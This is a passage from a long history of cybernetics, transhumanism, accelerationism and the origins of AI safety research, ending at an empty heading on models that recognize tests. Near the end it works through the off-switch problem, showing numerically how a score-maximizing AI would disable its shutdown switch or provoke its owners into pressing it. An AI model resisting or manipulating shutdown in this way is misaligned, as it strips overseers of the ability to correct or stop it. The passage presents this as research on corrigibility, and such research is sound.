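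Three years after the manifesto appeared in print, Turchin and Joslyn revised this passage with Heylighen in *Super- and/or Meta-being(s)*. They still expected the integrated part of humanity to control the universe, but they now called the cosmos an "arena for evolution" instead of a "battlefield". They cut the sentence that left the rest of humanity as plankton and the one about being unable to compete. The comparison to plankton remained only in a remark about how hopeless it would be to crowd these people into rockets for a journey of fifty generations.

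### Whether people have to integrate

Turchin and Joslyn saw a contradiction in their own program. They called integration "an evolutionary necessity", without which humanity would stop developing and perish. But they also held that development now depends on free, creative individuals, so integration that suppressed freedom, as under totalitarianism, would be fatal too. They thought evolution had solved this problem before. Cells in a body still metabolize and divide, and the whole organism depends on this to live. A super-being would likewise depend on the free will of its members.

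This comparison weakens their argument, because if people were to a super-being as cells are to a body, they would probably have much less freedom than they have now. Cells in a body divide when signals from the rest of the body allow it. Many never divide again, some die when signaled to, and a cell that divides whenever it can is the beginning of a cancer. Turchin had written in 1977 that systems lose abilities when they join a larger one, because each specializes.

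The claim of necessity is just as doubtful. Bacteria have lived for more than three billion years without joining into anything like an animal, and they show no sign of dying out. Heylighen and Campbell (1995), in *Selection of Organization at the Social Level*, quote the biologist Leo Buss on how rarely close integration happens. Of 23 groups of single-celled organisms, 17 have produced multicellular forms, but only plants, fungi and animals developed specialized cells in more than a handful of species.

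Heylighen and the psychologist Donald Campbell explain this by competition among the cooperators. Suppose ten neighbors have $10 each, and a common fund doubles whatever they pay in and divides it equally among them. If all ten pay, each ends up with $20. If one keeps his money, the fund pays everyone $18, and he ends up with $28. Everyone gains from the fund, but the one who doesn't contribute gains most. Natural selection will favor such free riders within a group even if they eventually ruin it.

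Ants have largely escaped this trap because their workers are sterile and can spread their genes only by helping the colony. Heylighen and Campbell conclude that humans, who have children of their own, are "profoundly ambivalent" about society. People hold their groups together with shared beliefs, mutual supervision, laws and markets, but all of these work imperfectly. Shared beliefs also tend to make a group hostile to outsiders, which suggests that several super-beings might not get along.

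Heylighen and Campbell have a further objection to a world government. Selection can improve the organization of colonies, and to some extent of nations, because badly organized ones die out and others replace them. But there is only one world, so no competition between worlds can favor the better integrated ones. This is a strong argument against relying on natural selection, but a weaker one against Turchin and Joslyn, who thought conscious effort had taken over from it. Governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, for example, even though no competition between worlds pushed them to. But they did so because they saw the danger and chose to act, and they could have failed, so integration that depends on such choices is not an evolutionary necessity.

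The engineer William Powers went further and denied that societies are control systems at all. For him, a control system needs a goal, a sensor, a way to compare the sensor's reading with the goal, and a means of acting on the difference. Individuals have all of these, but a society has no single goal or perception of its own. He said that two blacksmiths controlling the same hammer can strike twice as hard but will hit the anvil more often than the horseshoe. Heylighen and Campbell take a middle position, arguing that societies constrain their members but are much less integrated than organisms.

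### The global brain

Turchin called language an extension of the brain, shared by all members of society. Heylighen, of the Free University of Brussels, developed this into the idea of a global brain, in which people, computers and data form one thinking system. In the mid-1990s he and Johan Bollen tested a miniature version, a web of 150 common English nouns. Readers moved from word to word by choosing links, and the software strengthened every link they used. If someone went from "dog" to "animal" to "cat", it also strengthened a direct link from "dog" to "cat". The links began at random but came to resemble the associations people make between words.

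A web like this can learn, but it has no purpose of its own. The readers wanted related words, and the researchers wrote the rules for strengthening links. Powers's objection therefore also applies to the global brain. A search engine or social network does compare results with a target, but the company that runs it sets that target. "Global brain" is a reasonable name for a system in which people solve problems together, but it is misleading if it suggests that the system has goals of its own.

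In *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), Heylighen replied to Chalmers's version of the argument for an intelligence explosion. He argued that intelligence can't develop in a closed system, like a brain in a vat, because it is rooted in rich interaction with the world through senses and movement. He also argued that repeated self-improvement will tend to settle down. He concluded that superhuman intelligence could emerge only in a distributed form, as a global brain.

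### Repeated square roots

Heylighen illustrated the claim about self-improvement with square roots. If someone enters 0.01 into a calculator and keeps pressing the square root key, the display shows 0.1, 0.32, 0.56 and 0.75, then rises by smaller and smaller amounts until it reaches 1 and stays there. In von Foerster's terms, 1 is an eigenform of the operation. If successive machines improve in the same way, each will be better than the last, but there will be no explosion.

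The comparison shows that repetition doesn't guarantee runaway growth. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks it does, including Good, who called the explosion unquestionable. But the result depends on which operation is repeated. If 1.1 is squared repeatedly, the result passes a billion on the eighth squaring.

A slightly more general rule shows how little the square root settles. Let x be a machine's ability, and suppose that it builds a successor with ability

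c × x^a,

where c and a are constants. Heylighen's case has c = 1 and a = 0.5. For any a below 1, ability levels off at c^(1/(1 − a)). With c = 2 and a starting ability of 1, the final levels are:

| a | Ability levels off at |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 1,024 |
| 0.99 | about 10³⁰ |
| 1 | never, because it doubles every time |

Even if self-improvement always levels off, it may do so just above the human level or far beyond it. The constant c may also rise over time as companies give their machines more computing power.

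Turchin had used an image that suggests the opposite. In the chapter *From Step to Step*, he describes a baby at the bottom of a giant staircase. For years it can't climb even one step, but once it can, it can climb them all. He applied this to people, who learned to make tools and then tools for making tools. The image assumes that all the steps are the same height, just as the square root assumes that the gains shrink. Both assume an answer to the question of what happens when an AI system works on its successor, which only measurements of AI research can answer. The measurements so far show that AI speeds up this research, but not whether the gains compound.

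### Heylighen's forecasts and AI's record to December 2026

Recent results in mathematics count against Heylighen's claim about rich interaction. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The next month an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), and the proof-checking language Lean confirmed the main result. Neither result required AI to have a body or senses. A proof checker does give a model contact with something outside itself, but it only reports whether an argument is valid and where it fails, which is not high-bandwidth interaction with the world.

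Heylighen can answer that these models never were brains in a vat, because they learned from text by people who had bodies and had spent their lives dealing with the world. Meta trained its Llama 3 models in 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments, which would take a person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day roughly 250,000 years to read. This reply gives good reason to doubt that a machine could have become intelligent in isolation, but it changes the claim. If a machine can inherit the results of people's experience, it doesn't need the same experience to surpass them, at least in some fields.

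Tests on ordinary professional work give Heylighen more support. The research group Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work and published the results in November 2026 as *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts, struggled to identify the key findings and preferred their own output to better work by people. However, two Claude models analyzed a data center as well as a contractor would.

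These weaknesses fit Heylighen's view that people and machines do better together, but they don't show that a lack of senses and movement causes them. Epoch's employees also do most of their work at a desk. A model that is poor at judging its own drafts might improve with better training, without a body.

Much of the best work is now done by the kind of network he forecast. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math finished a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of about 15,000 pages. According to the company's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, dozens of AI agents directed by its staff completed the work in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. That month Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a refutation of two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. An internal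 Anthropic model produced the original proof, which they simplified and strengthened.

But Heylighen wrote that superhuman intelligence could emerge *only* in a distributed form, and the proof by Anthropic's model counts against this. He could reply that any model trained on human writing is part of the global brain, but then no AI system that learned from people could prove him wrong. His forecast would also no longer rule out the singularity he was arguing against, since one company could keep such a model on its own computers and use it to build a better one.

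The people in these networks may also matter less over time. Groups of AI agents fit Turchin's definition of a metasystem better than groups of people do, because a company can copy a model as often as it likes and put another program in charge of the copies. The copies have no offspring to favor, so they lack the main motive that Heylighen and Campbell found for free riding among people. The next metasystem transition might therefore join machines to one another and exclude most people, including those who hoped to become super-beings.

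## How cybernetic ideas reached transhumanists and accelerationists

Turchin and his colleagues named their project after cybernetics. Most other believers in merger or the singularity picked up cybernetic ideas secondhand, from a catalog for commune members, an economist's theory of markets, or a circle of philosophers who admired runaway feedback. They learned little of the mathematics and paid little attention to Wiener's warnings.

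### The Whole Earth network

In the winter of 1964, students demanding free speech at Berkeley punched "STRIKE" into blank computer cards and hung them around their necks. To them, computers stood for bureaucracy and war. By the mid-1990s, many Americans expected networked computers to do away with bureaucracy. Turner's *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* traces much of this change to Stewart Brand, a former army photographer who spent three decades introducing bohemians to engineers.

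Brand learned to think about systems at Stanford from the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who taught that organisms and their surroundings constantly shape each other. In 1958, Brand wrote in his diary that "the responsibility of evolution is on each individual man" (quoted in Turner, 2006, *Stewart Brand Meets the Cybernetic Counterculture*). He then began spending time with artists who were reading Wiener. John Brockman, who introduces Turner's chapter, remembers visiting Brand in 1968. The two men underlined a copy of *Cybernetics* that the composer John Cage had given Brockman, while Brand's wife and a layout artist spent the day working on the first *Whole Earth Catalog*.

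The *Catalog* recommended tools to people setting up communes, including deerskin jackets, geodesic domes, Wiener's books and Hewlett-Packard calculators. According to The Sun, the first issue declared, "We are as gods and might as well get good at it." Turner thinks Wiener appealed to young people who had grown up afraid of nuclear war because his books let them see the world as a single pattern of information. They had also given up on party politics and put their hopes in technology and new ways of thinking. Turner believes this is why Brand's circle later got on so well with free-market Republicans. In his view, big business did not corrupt their ideals because they had never objected much to business.

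Brand also knew the second-order cyberneticians. A memoir published by Edge places him at a conference with Bateson and von Foerster, and his 1974 book *Two Cybernetic Frontiers* contains conversations with Bateson and a report on computer hackers. In 1976 he interviewed Bateson and Mead for his magazine, *CoEvolution Quarterly* (Brand, Bateson and Mead, *For God's Sake, Margaret*). In the interview, Bateson complained that computer scientists study a box with an input and an output, whereas Wiener had studied the whole circuit, including what lies outside the box.

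Bateson's ideas fit badly with the *Catalog*'s motto. He distrusted conscious purpose because someone pursuing a goal usually sees only part of the system and damages the rest. Readers of Brand's publications could therefore learn from cybernetics either to take charge of evolution or to be very careful about trying.

Some evidence suggests that future transhumanists moved in the same circles. A 1975 issue of *CoEvolution Quarterly* contains a conversation between Bateson and the governor of California, several pieces on space colonies, and an article by Eric Drexler on mining in space. Drexler later proposed nanotechnology, the building of machines from individual molecules, which became one of the transhumanists' favorite hopes. Readers of the issue encountered both men's ideas, but this does not show that Drexler took anything from Bateson.

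Kevin Kelly, who had edited Brand's *Whole Earth Review*, became executive editor of *Wired* when it started in 1993. He described the world as a series of interlocking information systems that were wearing away the old bureaucracies. His book *Out of Control* (1994) retold the history of feedback from early regulators onward and welcomed machines that nobody fully controls, which Wiener had considered a danger. That year *Wired* introduced its readers to a group of Californians who called themselves Extropians.

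### What the Extropians took

The Extropians' leader, the British-born philosopher Max More, gave the word "transhumanism" its present meaning in 1990. The biologist Julian Huxley had already used it in 1957 for "man remaining man, but transcending himself", but More (2013) writes in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* that Huxley's usage came to light only years after the movement had coined the word again. The writer F. M. Esfandiary, who renamed himself FM-2030, was closer to being a founder than Huxley. He used "transhuman" in 1972 and later defined it as a "transitional human". His 1989 book contains questionnaires that rate readers on matters such as how much they travel and whether they have altered their bodies.

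None of this required cybernetics. More's list of forerunners runs from the Renaissance philosopher Pico della Mirandola through the Marquis de Condorcet, who suggested in 1795 that the human lifespan might have no assignable limit, to the British scientists J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal in the 1920s, but it does not include Wiener. Even the idea of merger is older than cybernetics. In 1929, nineteen years before Wiener named the field, Bernal imagined brains that lived in cylinders and joined into compound minds. More credits people from the world of cybernetics, von Neumann and Good, only when he discusses superintelligent machines.

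The word "extropy" sounds borrowed from information theory. Tom W. Bell, who founded the magazine *Extropy* with More in 1988, coined it as a counterpart to "entropy". In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1996) defined it as a measure of intelligence, information, energy, vitality and several other things. Unlike Shannon's entropy, which can be calculated from a list of probabilities, extropy cannot be calculated, because information and vitality have no common unit. More explains that he intended a metaphor. By 2003 his definition no longer mentioned information.

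The Extropians drew most on the idea of self-organization. More (1991) argued in *Order Without Orderers* that many of the world's most complex things have no designer. Languages, species and markets all arise because their parts follow rules. He discussed markets at greatest length, arguing that a central planner cannot collect the knowledge needed to run an economy because much of it consists of skills that people cannot put into words. Prices reflect that knowledge without anyone having to explain it. He found the same principle in neural networks, which organize themselves when they receive feedback on their output. He concluded that governments should not plan how people improve themselves, and that abolishing the US Food and Drug Administration would be a good first step.

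More does not mention Wiener in the body of the essay. He took his main distinction, between grown and constructed orders, from a 1973 chapter by the economist Friedrich Hayek, who remarks there that cybernetics also studies self-organizing systems. Hayek had attended von Foerster's symposium on the subject in the early 1960s. "The Road to Servomechanisms" (2016), by the economist Gabriel Oliva, traces the influence of cybernetics on Hayek. There is thus a documented route from cybernetics to the Extropians through Hayek.

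Wiener had rejected this use of his ideas. In *Cybernetics* he called the belief that free competition keeps an economy stable a "simple-minded theory" and cited booms and slumps as evidence against it. Suppose farmers decide how much corn to plant based on last year's price. If the price is $10 too high, they plant too much, and the next year it is $5 too low, then $2.50 too high, and so on until it settles. But if they respond three times as strongly, the errors are $10, −$15 and $22.50. The swings grow as they did for the thermostat with k = 2.5, even though all the farmers are acting sensibly and respecting each other's property.

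The example shows that a market can coordinate people's knowledge and still be unstable. It doesn't refute More's argument against central planning, because real farmers can store grain and look ahead, which dampens the swings, and a planner who relied on last year's figures would have the same trouble. More wrote that self-organization requires rules with the right structure, and he thought private property supplied them, but property rights do not determine how strongly or how quickly people respond to a price.

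More later found support in complexity theory, a newer science of systems with many interacting parts. He told the Ottawa Citizen (1995) that its discoveries pointed to "a system without people in the middle". In an email that More (1996) quotes in *RE: The Extropian Principles*, the Swedish transhumanist Anders Sandberg wrote that spontaneous order also had implications for AI and medicine, but that many Extropians seemed most interested in applying it to society.

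### Runaway feedback as an ideal

Max More admired systems that nobody steers because he expected them to produce order. At about the same time, the British philosophers Sadie Plant and Nick Land admired such systems for their disorder. Their essay *Cyberpositive* (Plant and Land, 1994), first presented at a 1992 symposium on drug culture, begins with a list of disasters that includes global warming, software viruses and collapsing families. Plant and Land treat all this as a sign that the future is coming together, and think people see it as a crisis only because they misunderstand it.

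The debt to cybernetics is explicit here. *Renegade Academia*, the music critic Simon Reynolds's history of the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit that formed around the pair at Warwick, explains the title as a reworking of Wiener's ideas. Plant and Land preferred positive feedback to the negative feedback Wiener valued, especially the tendency of markets to create disorder and weaken whatever tries to control them. Plant and Land were right about Wiener's emphasis, although he did not want societies to stand still. Magoroh Maruyama had also drawn attention to positive feedback in 1963, but he did not conclude that people should want more of it.

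Positive feedback amplifies a change in either direction, which makes it an odd thing to admire for its own sake. A thermostat wired backwards will heat a warm room further and cool a cold one further. Rising prices can attract buyers who push them higher still, and falling prices can frighten owners into selling, which pushes them lower. A boom and a bank run are equally "cyberpositive". Plant and Land could accept this because they welcomed the loss of control, but it is more of a problem for the people who took up their ideas later.

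These people include supporters of accelerationism, the view that society should speed up technological and economic change. Land, who had by then become an influence on the far right, wrote an introduction to it in 2017 that still relied on cybernetics. He described governors and thermostats as devices that keep things in place, and said that accelerationism had only ever been about whatever escapes them. Others have drawn different political conclusions from the same idea. In 2013 Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek published a left-wing manifesto for accelerating beyond capitalism. Plant turned to feminism because, according to Lê's *The Most Radical Philosopher* (2022), she discovered that machines were becoming more autonomous.

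The investor Marc Andreessen brought Land's vocabulary to Silicon Valley in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023). Andreessen credits Land with the phrase "techno-capital machine" and predicts that this machine of markets and innovation will keep spiraling upward and make people richer. He kept Land's loop but added the goal of benefiting people, which Land's version lacked. Directing the loop toward that goal depends on sources such as customers, courts or engineers who notice when things go wrong, and these provide largely negative feedback.

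### The dispute over descent

In *Engineering Humans* (2016), the cultural historian Hallvard Haug traces the ambition to improve people from eugenics through cybernetics and the cyborg to transhumanism. Andrew Pickering, however, thinks cybernetics at its best is almost the opposite of transhumanism. He argued this in *H-: Brains, Selves and Spirituality in the History of Cybernetics*, a paper for an April 2008 workshop at Arizona State University that was published on the website Metanexus.

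Pickering admits he knew almost nothing about transhumanism when the invitation came. For the sake of argument, he defines it by its most extreme goal, "cybernetic immortality", or moving a person's consciousness into a computer. His main objection is that this goal assumes we already know what a human being essentially is, namely a conscious, reasoning mind. He thinks the Enlightenment invented this picture, and he fears transhumanists would make it permanent. He also argues that a mind depends on its material surroundings, so an uploaded person would become someone the planners had not expected.

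One historical account distinguishes two kinds of cybernetics. Transhumanists draw on the branch concerned with information and computers. The British branch treated the brain as an organ for adapting to a world that can always surprise it. Grey Walter's tortoises found their way around a room without any internal picture of it, and Ashby's homeostat reached a stable state without thinking. On this view, people don't know in advance what they are capable of and have to experiment. For example, Walter discovered in 1945 that a strobe light flickering at the right speed makes people see moving patterns with their eyes closed, and Stafford Beer taught tantric yoga.

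Pickering even finds a British form of immortality. Around 1960, Beer and Pask hoped to train a pond, or a set of metal threads, to run a factory. The manager would reward the pond's better decisions until it performed well enough, and then retire. The manager's skill would survive in the pond, but consciousness would not. Pickering attributes the project's failure to the difficulty of "getting adaptive systems to care about our projects". This is a bigger obstacle than he suggests, since it is also the central problem of making AI safe.

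Michael LaTorra, a transhumanist and Zen priest, answers Pickering in *H+: Transhumanism*, also on Metanexus. He points out that many transhumanists want longer-lived bodies and have no interest in uploading, and that Pickering cited only one secondary source about them. He also denies believing in a human essence, since he regards the self as a pattern that changes from moment to moment. In a 2008 reply, *Pickering on "transhumanism"*, a blogger complains that none of the five critical essays he had read from the same issue gave a clear and plausible account of transhumanism.

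LaTorra is right about the movement. Pickering regrets that people now dream of uploading when they could dream of giving themselves wings, but seventeen years earlier More had predicted "new and exotic somatic forms" in space habitats. The Extropians wanted endless change, so their critics had more reason to fear that change would never stop than that it would. But LaTorra also says that someone could copy the pattern of a self onto a different kind of body or machine. Pickering asked whether the material makes a difference to the self, and calling the self a pattern assumes that it does not.

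Pickering's two branches are also harder to separate than he suggests. Good, who predicted the intelligence explosion, and Turing both belonged to the Ratio Club with Walter and Ashby, and Ashby proposed amplifying intelligence. The idea of the cyborg came from Clynes and Kline, who were American but built on homeostasis, the process Pickering uses to explain British cyberneticians' view of the brain. Uploading fits his account of an inheritance from information theory, which Hayles had also argued for, but the ideas of implants and superintelligent machines come at least as much from the cybernetics he admires.

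### Religious and eugenic ancestry

Other critics trace transhumanism to less respectable sources than Wiener. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compares the books of Moravec and Kurzweil with Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. Both describe a corrupt or limited world, expect a sudden break, and promise new bodies in a better world. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the astrophysicist and journalist Adam Becker makes a related complaint about an ideology of technological salvation that reduces every problem to a technical one, makes its believers money, and offers them a way to transcend death.

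The usual reply is that where an idea came from doesn't settle whether it is true. Von Foerster's "Doomsday" equation had a biblical name, but it failed because people had fewer children. A resemblance to religion is still a reason to check the forecasts more carefully, since people who badly want to live forever may overestimate their chances, but the checks have to be about computers and brains. Becker does much of this, and the strength of his technical objections to space colonies and endless growth doesn't depend on whether transhumanists have religious hopes.

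In "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024), Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres group transhumanism and Extropianism with five related movements, including effective altruism and longtermism, and argue that the race to build general AI continues the eugenicists' attempt to create superior beings. Their clearest link between transhumanism and eugenics is Huxley, who was president of Britain's Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. More's account of the word "transhumanism" weakens this link but does not remove it, because he lists Haldane and Bernal among possible indirect influences. Steve Fuller adds that the people who revived transhumanism in the 1990s would have found a biomedical version like Huxley's too limited.

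Gebru and Torres also argue that nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, and that engineers should build systems for defined tasks. This argument doesn't depend on tracing anyone's ideas back to eugenics. A sound result also remains sound if a eugenicist produced it. The statistician R. A. Fisher held a chair of eugenics in London, and scientists of every political persuasion still use his statistical methods.

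The origins of an idea matter more when it is a value than when it is a forecast or a theorem, because no experiment can show that a value is bad. Any claim that some people are "better" depends on someone's standard. More's 1991 essay shows both how far the Extropians had moved from the old eugenics and how much they still shared with it. He expected parents to choose their children's genes in order to remove "deficiencies", and insisted that governments should have no say, which rules out the forced sterilizations of the twentieth century. But he also proposed to slow population growth by ending education subsidies and welfare benefits that encourage large families. He justified this by the cost to society, not by heredity, but it would have affected poor parents most.

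## What AI safety research took from cybernetics

Some of the first people to work full-time on AI safety came from the same circles as the Extropians, and most of them knew cybernetics only at second hand. A few later read the originals, and others reached similar ideas by a different route. A link between the two fields may therefore be an influence, a rediscovery or only a resemblance, and each needs different evidence:

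- An influence needs a record of contact, such as a citation, a letter or a recollection, and some sign that the contact made a difference. A citation alone may be decoration that an author added afterward.
- A rediscovery needs evidence that someone had the idea before finding out that somebody else had published it.
- A resemblance needs an exact statement of what the two ideas share, because almost anything with a loop in it looks like cybernetics. It is also hard to prove that there was no contact, since people pick up ideas without knowing where they came from.

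John Wentworth cited the good regulator theorem by name, criticized it and repaired it, so its influence is clear. Another clear case is *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986) by Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores. According to the American Society for Cybernetics, the book drew on Maturana and Pask for an alternative approach when people had begun to doubt the value of AI. Cyborgism, by contrast, took little from Clynes and Kline besides the word "cyborg".

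### The split between AI and cybernetics

AI researchers had deliberately moved away from cybernetics. In 1955 John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth College, used the term "artificial intelligence" in a proposal for a summer research project. In *Review of The Question of Artificial Intelligence by Bloomfield*, McCarthy (1988) wrote that he invented the term partly "to escape association with 'cybernetics'". He thought cybernetics' focus on analog feedback was misguided, and he didn't want to have to accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him.

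McCarthy had given another reason in a note called *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987). He and Claude Shannon had been collecting papers for a book, which they called *Automata Studies* because Shannon wanted a title that didn't sound arrogant. McCarthy found many of the papers pedestrian, and for the summer project he wanted "to nail the flag to the mast". The two reasons are compatible, but both are recollections from some thirty years later. The book included Ashby's essay on the intelligence amplifier, though McCarthy didn't say which papers had disappointed him.

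McCarthy also disagreed with the cyberneticians about method. He thought the way to make an intelligent machine was to program a computer, and he wrote that Wiener, von Neumann, McCulloch and Ashby had not thought in those terms. Turing had, in a 1950 article, but when McCarthy asked a panel of AI researchers around 1979 whether any of them had read it early in their work, none had. This weakens Umpleby's view that AI is a continuation of Turing's and von Neumann's cybernetics. Asaro's *An historical essay on cybernetics* similarly traces AI to cyberneticians' attempts to simulate the brain. The case for influence is stronger for some cyberneticians than for others. Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, told McCarthy that he had disagreed with Wiener and von Neumann and owed them nothing, but he did acknowledge McCulloch and Pitts.

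During the 1960s, AI's leaders drew firm boundaries around their field, according to *Conjoined Twins* in Communications of the ACM. Four of the first eleven winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, worked on AI, and all four had come to believe in programs that manipulate symbols. Allen Newell, one of the four, recalled that researchers who preferred continuous systems "ended up in electrical-engineering departments". AI had inherited simulated neurons from cybernetics, but in the 1970s and 1980s researchers cited work on them much less often than work on symbols.

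Nearly all of today's leading AI systems are neural networks, so AI safety researchers spend most of their time on distant descendants of McCulloch and Pitts's model. Neural networks are probably the most important thing the field took from cybernetics, even if few of its members learned about them as part of cybernetics. AI's break from cybernetics was incomplete in another way too. McCarthy gave much of the credit for AI's early government funding to J. C. R. Licklider, who had spoken at a Macy conference.

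Cybernetics meanwhile shrank. Umpleby reports that the American Society for Cybernetics lost its journal to the publisher in arbitration, held no meetings in the late 1970s and usually had fewer than 400 members. In 1987 it decided to concentrate almost entirely on second-order cybernetics, and membership fell to about a hundred. University programs closed when their founders retired, and Umpleby thinks the shortage of programs explains why people keep reinventing the field's ideas. Malapi-Nelson (2015), in *Merging the Natural with the Artificial*, looks for the cause of the field's collapse in its philosophy rather than its funding.

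### From the Extropians to the Singularity Institute

As a teenager in the 1990s, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about superintelligence on the Extropians' mailing list. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its mission was to build safe advanced AI because of the enormous good such a system could do, as Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023) recount in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*. Yudkowsky expected the first "self-modifying transhuman AI" to have the potential for almost absolute physical power. He thought people could still control it if they made it "Friendly", meaning benevolent and generally good for humanity. Its main goal would be to become friendlier, and it would revise its idea of friendliness as it learned.

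The institute later stopped trying to hasten advanced AI and concentrated on its dangers. Burden and colleagues say it is unclear exactly when this happened. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2012. Nick Bostrom took a similar path. He co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and in 2005 founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which studied threats to human survival.

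These careers are better evidence of transhumanist origins than the ideas alone are. They also help explain the institute's first plan, since people who hoped a superintelligence would cure aging had a reason to hurry. They explain the change of plan less well, because hoping to live forever doesn't by itself make anyone expect AI to be dangerous.

Burden and colleagues trace ideas rather than social circles. Their account of the early years runs from Turing and Good to Vinge and Kurzweil, so it includes a documented link between the Ratio Club and AI safety. Through that link, AI safety took mainly Good's paragraph on the intelligence explosion, not the theory of feedback. They mention *Frankenstein*, Samuel Butler and Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics as forerunners of the worry about disobedient creations, but they don't mention Wiener's 1960 article.

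### The rediscovery of Wiener

A user of LessWrong, the web forum Yudkowsky started in 2009, later found that article and was struck by how much it overlapped with the forum's discussions. In a post, the user set Wiener's passages on the war game, the sorcerer's apprentice and the purpose put into the machine beside Yudkowsky's 2001 design for a Friendly AI and his 2007 essay "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes".

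The order of events suggests that Yudkowsky rediscovered Wiener's ideas, since the comparison with Wiener came after Yudkowsky's works and surprised one reader. But that reader's surprise doesn't show that Yudkowsky had never encountered them, and both men drew on old stories about wishes that go wrong.

In Yudkowsky's 2007 essay, a man whose mother is trapped in a burning building has a device that resets time until a specified outcome occurs. He asks for her to be far from the center of the building, and the gas main explodes and throws her out. Wiener had already drawn the moral that a machine may grant a request literally and defeat its purpose. The device itself is closer to Ashby's amplifier, which keeps disturbing a system until it settles in a state with the required property. Yudkowsky adds a point that Ashby neglected. A random search returns the most likely state that meets the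 condition, so if explosions are more likely than rescues, the condition needs to exclude explosions.

AI safety researchers also disagreed with Wiener, who thought complete intelligence and complete subservience were incompatible. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a brilliant machine could in principle have obedience as its only goal. But such a goal is hard to specify, as Nate Soares and colleagues showed in 2015 with the example of an off switch.

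Suppose an AI system gets 10 points for finishing its task, and there is a 30% chance that its owners will switch it off first. Its designers have to decide how many points it gets for being switched off.

- If they choose 2, it expects 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 points. Disabling the switch at a cost of 1 point would give it 9, so it disables the switch.
- If they choose 12, it expects 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 12 = 10.6. Provoking its owners into switching it off, also at a cost of 1 point, would give it 11, so it provokes them.
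- If they choose 10, it has no reason to do either. But now consider a gamble that leads to 20 points or none with equal probability. If the system can get itself switched off whenever the gamble fails, it averages 15 points, so it takes the risk.

Wiener had only compared machines to slaves. The calculation supports his conclusion, at least for machines that maximize a score, without assuming that the machine resents its position.

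Stuart Russell and others have since quoted Wiener's sentence about purpose so often that the article has also become an influence. Researchers who first read about the problem in Russell's work may have learned it partly from Wiener.

### Agents inside the world they model

Two subjects in AI safety closely resemble second-order cybernetics, which includes the observer in the system. One is embedded agency, the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces it with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. Nothing in the game can change his brain. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She is smaller than that world, so she can't hold a complete model of it in her head. She is also made of the same material as the world,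 so events in it can alter her.

The usual theory of rational choice fits Alexei. Its purest form is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable world that agrees with what it has observed so far. It gives each world a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length in bits of the program that describes it, so a world with a 10-bit program counts eight times as much as one with a 13-bit program. AIXI then picks the action with the highest expected reward. But AIXI is not computable, so no world it considers can contain it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that when two such agents meet, each is part of the other's environment. Neither can then consider its true environment even as a possibility, and the usual guarantees about AIXI's performance no longer apply.

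Emmy has trouble even with trivial decisions. Suppose she may take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. She decides by looking for a proof about what each choice would bring. If she finds a proof that $5 is better, she takes it, and otherwise she takes the $10. Let P be the statement "If Emmy takes the $5 she gets $5, and if she takes the $10 she gets nothing." The argument then goes as follows:

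1. Suppose that P has a proof. Given enough time, Emmy will find it and take the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true. The second half is also true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, and she did not take the $10.
3. So if P has a proof, P is true. Emmy knows her own program, so she can prove this.
4. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb states that whenever someone can prove "if P has a proof, P is true", they can prove P itself.
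5. Emmy therefore proves P and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The $10 looks worthless only because she isn't going to take it, and more thinking doesn't help because the reasoning contains no error.

Much of this matches von Foerster's ideas. Alexei watches the universe through a peephole, while Emmy is part of it. The boundary of the self also depends on who draws it, since two robots that run the same program and have had the same experiences can each regard themselves as controlling one body or both. Emmy's belief about the $10 is an eigenform because acting on it makes it true. Herbert Simon's pollster looked for a forecast that would still be accurate after it was published, and P is such a forecast, though acting on it costs Emmy $5.

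The two theories are similar but have different purposes. Von Foerster thought that no argument could settle whether we are apart from the universe or part of it, so people must choose. Demski and Garrabrant treat Emmy's place inside the world as a fact, and a robot that believes it is outside the world can still crush its own computer. Von Foerster also concluded that objectivity is nonsense, whereas Emmy's problem presupposes an objective world in which her own action is one of the facts. He told people to take responsibility for their choices and to increase the number of choices open to them, but Emmy can already choose between two bills and needs a method for comparing them.

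Demski and Garrabrant start from AIXI and decision theory, not from cybernetics, and their approach has led to mathematics that others can check. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines a version of AIXI that predicts its own actions by the same rules it uses to predict its observations. The results are mixed, although researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this version would fail.

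### Models that recognize tests

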